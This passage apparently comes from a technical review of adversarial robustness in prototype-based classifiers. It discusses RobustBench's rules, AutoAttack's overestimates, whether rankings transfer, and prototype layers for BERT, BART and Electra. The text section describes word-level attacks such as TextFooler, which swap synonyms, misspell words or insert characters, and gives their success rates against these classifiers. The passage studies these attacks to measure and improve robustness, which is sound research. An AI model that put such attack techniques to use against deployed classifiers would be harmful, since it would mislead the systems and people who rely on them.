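Photographs also vary in lighting, background and viewpoint. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it slightly. This moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is more than the 3.6 between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels. *t-SNE-CUDA* (2018) applied t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, to the raw pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST digits formed clear groups, but CIFAR-10 images that were close together were likely to belong to many different classes.

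This explains why prototypes on raw pixels lead in proven ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST but trail on CIFAR-10, where they classify only about half of the clean images correctly. Their margins are not obviously worse there. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, the retention rate is 85% for Voráček and Hein's prototypes and between 76% and 90% for the GloRob network. The images that the prototypes classify correctly are mostly easy ones, which raises their retention rate, but clean accuracy still accounts for most of the gap in proven accuracy.

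ABS, the generative classifier with the best ℓ2 robustness on MNIST in 2018, had the same problem. It reached only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment by Schott and colleagues.

### RobustBench's rules

Most claims about the state of the art on photographs refer to RobustBench. Its adversarial leaderboards fix the norm and budget at ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR images and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that perturbations this small should not change the correct label.

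Three restrictions keep out models on which standard attacks tend to fail without the model being robust.

| Requirement | Reason | Excluded example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are not zero in general | Gradient attacks get no direction, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker | A network that rounds its inputs |
| The same input always gives the same output | Random outputs make gradients noisy, and robust accuracy itself needs a new definition | Randomized smoothing |
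| No optimisation loop when classifying an input | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive | ABS |

ABS breaks the last rule because, for each class, it tries 8,000 random starting points and then takes 50 gradient steps to find the best reconstruction of the image. Researchers can attack all three kinds of model, but they have to design a specific attack for each. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard attacks appear.

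AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some entries that obey the rules. On one network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. AutoAttack left accuracy at 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack with 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

GLVQ, tangent LVQ and one-nearest-neighbour classification would all satisfy the rules if they output the negative distance to each class instead of only a label. They use no randomness, and with squared Euclidean distances the gradients are generally not zero. GLVQ and the nearest-neighbour rule take the minimum over a fixed list, which needs no optimisation loop. Tangent LVQ has to find the closest point in each subspace, but a formula gives the distance directly. If the columns of V are perpendicular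 directions of length 1, the squared distance from x to the subspace through w is

‖x − w‖² − ‖Vᵀ(x − w)‖²

Meeting the rules would not guarantee a reliable score, because a usable gradient can still point away from the nearest boundary, as in the earlier example on a line. For GLVQ and one-nearest-neighbour, the exact calculation would be better than AutoAttack.

RobustBench also has no MNIST leaderboard, so these models could compete only on photographs, where their low clean accuracy would hold down their scores.

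RobustBench scores can serve as targets for models that are not on the leaderboard. A prototype classifier is certainly more robust than a listed network if its proven robust accuracy exceeds the network's score at the same norm and perturbation budget. The absence of prototype classifiers from the leaderboard is not evidence of how robust they are. Patterns among the listed models may not extend to prototype classifiers, since all the networks available for download in the original release were residual networks.

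### Whether rankings persist

Among such networks, robustness on CIFAR-10 does carry over to similar images. Croce and colleagues tested their collection of networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, on newly sampled test images and on images of the same classes from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy on all three. But all the images came from the same classes, and the more robust networks often had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 too, which could explain part of the pattern.

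In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind left out of training. Both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy carried over to some extent, but visual similarity between the images, as measured by FID, was a poor predictor of how well they did.

The evidence that results carry over is weaker when the comparison is between families of classifiers. In the kernel-machine study, the Laplacian kernel machine was far more robust than the WideResNet on Fashion-MNIST at ℓ∞ 8/255, but less robust on the two character datasets at the same budget, although all three datasets have the same image format and number of classes. Results carry over no more reliably when the norm changes. The ℓ∞ leader on CIFAR-10 ranked in the bottom half in the other three norms,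 and Voráček and Hein's prototypes in LPIPS space lost nearly all their accuracy under small pixel attacks.

Robustness to natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, differs from adversarial robustness because no attacker chooses the worst corruption. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tested Adv-DPNP, the adversarially trained network with one prototype per class, on 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Its average accuracy was 0.57 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, which came second. Adv-DPNP also led by about 0.8 points on clean CIFAR-10 images in the comparison by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, so its lead under corruption may reflect better clean accuracy.

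*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) shows that results under corruption are a poor guide to results under attack. Its vision transformer, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% of its clean performance under corruption but only 18% under PGD. A competing model, ABMIL, kept 96% under corruption and 30% under PGD. But ABMIL started from a lower clean score on most datasets, so ZACH-ViT still had the best average rank on clean images, under corruption and under FGSM, and the second best under PGD. Which of the two ranks higher depends more on whether the score is absolute or relative to clean performance than on the type of disturbance.

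Even on one dataset, changing the attack can reorder a large collection of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which ranks image models on several qualities at once, found a rank correlation of 0.64 between robustness scores from a weaker test and from AutoAttack (1 would mean identical order). Switching to AutoAttack lowered the average score from 0.20 to 0.04, but the adversarially trained models still scored about 0.6 to 0.7. After the switch, only robust models remained in the overall top five. A change in ranking between two studies may therefore come from their attacks, even if they also used different datasets.

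### Prototypes for text

Attacks on text change characters or words instead of pixels. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested whether prototypes help against such changes. They used three language models, BERT, BART and Electra, to turn each text into an embedding. Their prototype version measures the embedding's distances to between 2 and 64 learned prototypes. A linear layer then chooses the label using all of these distances, so the model doesn't follow the nearest prototype rule.

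The main datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), AG News articles (four classes) and DBPedia encyclopedia entries (nine classes). Five black-box attacks replaced words with synonyms, misspelled them or inserted characters. The attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change a text, but the average similarity between original and altered texts was 0.97, as measured by a separate embedding model.

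In the targeted tests, the attacks ran directly against each model. The next table shows the success rate, in per cent, of TextFooler, one of the stronger attacks. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary language model first, then the one for the prototype version.

| Language model | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 76.5 / 62.2 | 71.9 / 45.5 | 100.0 / 73.1 |
| BERT | 88.8 / 70.5 | 61.3 / 41.0 | 99.9 / 79.8 |
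| Electra | 87.9 / 70.2 | 75.3 / 35.6 | 99.3 / 78.0 |

The prototype version had a lower attack success rate in all 45 combinations of language model, dataset and attack. But Sourati and colleagues chose its settings for the highest robustness, out of 270 options per language model, while the ordinary models had no comparable search. They report a similar trend in success rates when they average over all the settings, so selection alone doesn't explain the advantage. The results are less favourable for the share of words the attacks had to change. That share was larger for the prototype version in 71% of the combinations with the best settings, but in only 31% on average over the settings.

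The static tests used texts that had already fooled three other language models, so they depended on adversarial examples transferring between models. The prototype version was more accurate in 45 of 48 cases with the best settings, but in only 31% of cases when averaged over the settings. Adding adversarial texts to an ordinary model's training data helped more than prototypes did in 32 of the 45 cases where Sourati and colleagues compared them.

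Robustness fell when there were very few prototypes or when a strong penalty pulled the embeddings tightly around them. Two prototypes gave poor results, but using more than four made little difference. The study is good evidence that a well-tuned prototype layer can make these attacks less successful. It gives no guarantee like the pixel margin, because replacing one word can move the embedding by a large amount.

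### Tabular data

Prototype classifiers and decision trees are both used in practice on tabular data, such as loan applications, but robustness benchmarks for such data concentrate on neural networks. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) compared three network designs on three datasets and introduced CAA, an attack that combines gradient steps with a search and keeps each record plausible. *TabularBench* (Simonetto and Ghamizi, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five tasks in finance, healthcare and security. These models were also all deep networks, so neither benchmark compares them with prototype classifiers or trees. The kernel-machine study comes closest to comparing model families, but its results on tabular data were mixed.

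Tabular data also needs a different threat model from images. One column may hold an age in years and another an income in dollars, so a single perturbation budget for all columns makes sense only after rescaling. The choice of scale affects both the attack and the distances that a prototype classifier uses. Some values can't change, and others depend on each other. If a record lists three debts and their total, an attacker who lowers one debt must also lower the total.

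For Euclidean prototype classifiers, an evaluator could compute the smallest perturbation exactly under many of these constraints. The calculation already includes linear limits on pixel values, so the evaluator could add other linear rules, such as "the total equals the sum of the debts". Columns that hold categories or whole numbers would make the problem harder, because the attacker could not change them by arbitrary amounts.

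Trees have zero gradients almost everywhere, so the gradient steps in CAA would not work on them. But Voráček and Hein note that researchers can compute the exact robust accuracy of boosted decision stumps (sums of trees with a single split each) and the smallest adversarial perturbation for larger tree ensembles, although the second calculation scales poorly. On small tables with numerical columns, a researcher could therefore compare prototype-based classifiers and trees without relying on attacks for either, then test a neural network with CAA on the same records.
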